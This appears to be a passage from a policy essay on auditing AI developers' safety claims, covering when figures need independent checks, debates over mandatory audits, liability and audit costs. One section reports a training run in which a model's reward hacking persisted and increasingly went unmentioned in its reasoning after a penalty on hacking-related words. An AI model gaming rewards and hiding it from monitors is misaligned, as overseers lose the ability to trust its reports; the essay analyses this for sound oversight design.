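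Risk ratings require the most judgement. thezvi observes that developers increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole, which works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails badly if its leaders only want to appear safe. An auditor can't measure sincerity, but can ask the company which results would have led to a worse rating. If no result would have changed the rating, the tests weren't evidence for it. If the company wrote down its answer before the tests, the auditor can check whether the rating is consistent with that answer.

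An audited estimate needs an expiry condition, just as an internal one does. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when an important assumption fails. An audit of a July acceleration estimate should expire if the company starts using a much stronger model in August, even if nobody has found a mistake in the original work.

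### When a figure changes class

A rough figure needs more checking the closer it is to a threshold. The developer's 3% may need no outside check if the company's limit is 20%, but if the limit is 4%, someone independent should regrade the replies before anyone relies on the result.

Any figure within a fixed band around the limit, such as from half the limit to twice the limit, should get an independent check. With a limit of 4%, that would cover every rate from 2% to 8%. A fixed band is safer than one based on the developer's own margin of error, because a developer could avoid an audit by reporting too narrow a margin, and an honest company with a wide margin would face more audits than a careless one. An auditor should also test a few randomly chosen figures outside the band, because a badly wrong figure may be outside it only because of the error.

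An estimate doesn't become audit-grade just because it is important. If an estimated research speedup of 1.6 approaches a threshold of 2.0, it should become an audited estimate, because no audit could establish the exact value. Similarly, an informal poll about productivity can stay an ordinary estimate, but once Anthropic's survey of 16 staff became the main support for a claim about catastrophic risk, it needed complete records and an outside check.

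A figure should also become audit-grade when the developer sends it to a regulator or includes it in a share prospectus, because the same error then has more serious legal consequences. If the developer tells the regulator that "3% of attacks succeed", auditors need to check both the count and the evidence that the rate holds in real use.

All of this depends on evidence that the developer saved before it knew the figure would matter. The developer may have changed or deleted the tested version of the model by the time a regulator asks. Storing 400 replies of 500 tokens each takes only about a megabyte, so developers have little excuse for not keeping the replies from every safety test, including those they never expect to publish. Storing the model takes far more space, but outsiders can't rerun the tests without it.

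A figure can also go from audit-grade back to estimate. If a company retires a model, or strengthens its safeguards so much that a threshold no longer affects any decision, the old figure doesn't need another audit. The records should be kept, because later researchers may want to know how accurate the figure was.

### The dispute over standardising now

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for broad outside verification of developers' safety and security claims. They argue that a company deciding whether its own model is safe has a conflict of interest, and that close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. They also warn that without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful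 one at lower cost. British and American government evaluators have already found safety problems before some releases, and the developers then fixed them.

Some people on this side want more than voluntary measures. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that what companies publish depends on their goodwill, which he considers insufficient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators need a legal mandate.

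Others think evaluation is too immature to standardise. Karnofsky (2024) made an influential early version of this argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He compared AI with nuclear power, where risk assessments focus on a specific danger, damage to the reactor core. AI raises a much broader and vaguer set of risks, and at the time nobody had an example of the most dangerous systems to study. Karnofsky thought mature risk management could take decades, and that rules, or even pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress if they came too early.

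He still recommended that companies publish rough commitments early, notice what went wrong and revise them, as they do with their products. He also suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve the important open questions.

Two years later, part of his argument looks right. A 2024 rule that named particular biology tests might now require developers to run tests their models mostly pass. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers still can't evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that broader tests of AI agents add so many sources of variation that "it's a mess".

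But developers should still keep good records while tests are immature. A developer can state how many items it ran, on which model and with how many attempts, even if nobody agrees on which test is best. Companies also need these records to iterate, because a company can't tell whether this year's framework works better than last year's if it has lost the details of last year's tests. Karnofsky's own criteria are easy to check, since an outsider can count revisions and see which open questions a company has resolved.

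David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, goes further and has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). In an interview with CBS News, he suggested that fears of AI harming people are overblown and "becoming a panic". He holds developers responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Administration officials have also distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often want slower AI development.

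This criticism has some merit. If two qualified evaluators can look at the same evidence and reach opposite views of a risk, a government shouldn't treat either view as a measurement. An evaluator's beliefs may well influence such a judgement, but they are much less able to influence a recount of 12 harmful answers, which anyone with the replies can repeat. If outside tests are pseudoscience, so are most developers' own tests, because they use largely the same methods. Leaving safety to the developers would then mean relying on the same weak evidence with fewer people checking it.

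*why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attacks evaluation from the opposite direction. It argues that these regimes let companies continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. It quotes the UK's AISI as saying that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". One reader commented that evaluators make it easier to pass a binding law later, because lawmakers would only have to require companies to work with organisations that already exist.

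The essay is right that a clean audit doesn't prove a model safe, and this is a good reason never to call a risk rating audit-grade. That doesn't make audits useless. A government that put the burden of proof on developers would need reliable figures even more, because it would have to decide whether each developer had met that burden.

For now, the most defensible course is to standardise the records and leave the choice of tests open. Regulators could require the top rows of the table immediately and revise the rest as evaluation improves. The hardest disagreements would remain, but both sides would be arguing about the same numbers.

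### Do audits favour what is easy to count?

A developer that expects an audit may work on whatever the auditor measures. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. A Google training run shows how this could happen with safety figures.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report, which found that the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61% over the course of training. An auditor who checked only that figure would have confirmed a large improvement.

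Features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, from 888 to about 801. The 61% therefore reflects changes in the model's writing much more than changes in its behavior.

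Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. This was one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Seth and Sankarapu think governments face a similar problem. Companies want to release models quickly, countries want to stay competitive, and simple tests are easier to run than studies of a model's internal workings. All three favour evidence from visible behaviour. Once one law accepts such evidence, later laws are likely to do the same. They present this as a reason to expect the problem to persist, not as a proven cause.

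The objection is a good argument against auditing a single number. Google could see what was happening because it measured the solutions as well as the words. An auditor should look for a second measure that would get worse if the developer had improved only the first. For example, the auditor could pair a refusal rate with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, and an incident count with the share of staged incidents that the monitors catch. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures rather than just confirm the company's. Ulurmak and Kurban argue against merging results into one safety score, which would hide cases where one measure rises as another falls.

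These precautions won't remove the bias completely. Companies have limited staff, and preparing countable figures for an audit leaves them less time for vague but serious worries. The middle category, audited estimates, helps a little because it requires a reviewer to look at the figures that are hard to count.

### Could liability make staff less candid?

If an analyst writes that there is a 9% chance that the company has crossed a danger threshold, a court might later read it. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody write down the number. An audit meant to improve estimates would then lead to fewer of them, and managers would make the same decision with worse information.

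OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Employees who hear about the dispute may share less with an auditor, whichever side is right.

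Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect people who do safety research or auditing in good faith, as long as auditors follow established best practice. A similar rule could protect dated internal estimates that state their range and assumptions. It should not cover what a developer tells the public or a regulator, because otherwise the developer could announce that a risk was low while shielding an internal estimate that it was high.

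Auditors can also read an estimate without publishing it. Anthropic was more candid about its acceleration threshold in its private risk report than in the public one. If the law had required Anthropic to publish every internal document, its staff might have been less candid in the private version too. Letting METR read the private version kept that estimate candid while still revealing that the public one was misleading.

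Not estimating a risk can also expose a developer legally, because it may later find it hard to show that it took reasonable care. Liability could therefore either discourage or encourage written estimates. We don't know which effect is stronger, because nobody seems to have measured how liability changes what AI companies write down. Until someone does, it makes sense to attach penalties to published claims rather than to honest internal estimates that prove wrong.

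### Who can afford the checks?

Audits have fixed costs, which burden small companies most. The upper estimate for an audit at the most basic assurance level is $600,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but 12% for a start-up with $5 million. Large developers might welcome rules that their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

In 2025, after Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, Sacks accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage. He also blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. SB 53 has such a threshold, based on revenue.

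A revenue threshold protects start-ups but can miss dangerous models, because a company may train a very capable model before it has much revenue. Small developers can still keep audit-grade records, since logging the model version, items and attempts takes little work, which grows with the number of tests. A regulator could require those records from every developer of a frontier model and reserve full audits for large companies and for any model near a danger threshold.

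Making audits voluntary doesn't solve the cost problem. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper but never free, so companies responsible enough to agree to them would bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid. Requiring all large developers to be audited would remove that disadvantage.

Besides money, full audits require evaluators, and there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. An evaluator told NPR that many already get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. If every developer suddenly needed a full audit, the largest companies could reserve the best evaluators months ahead and leave small companies waiting. Regulators could limit this by phasing in full audits as the number of qualified evaluators grows.
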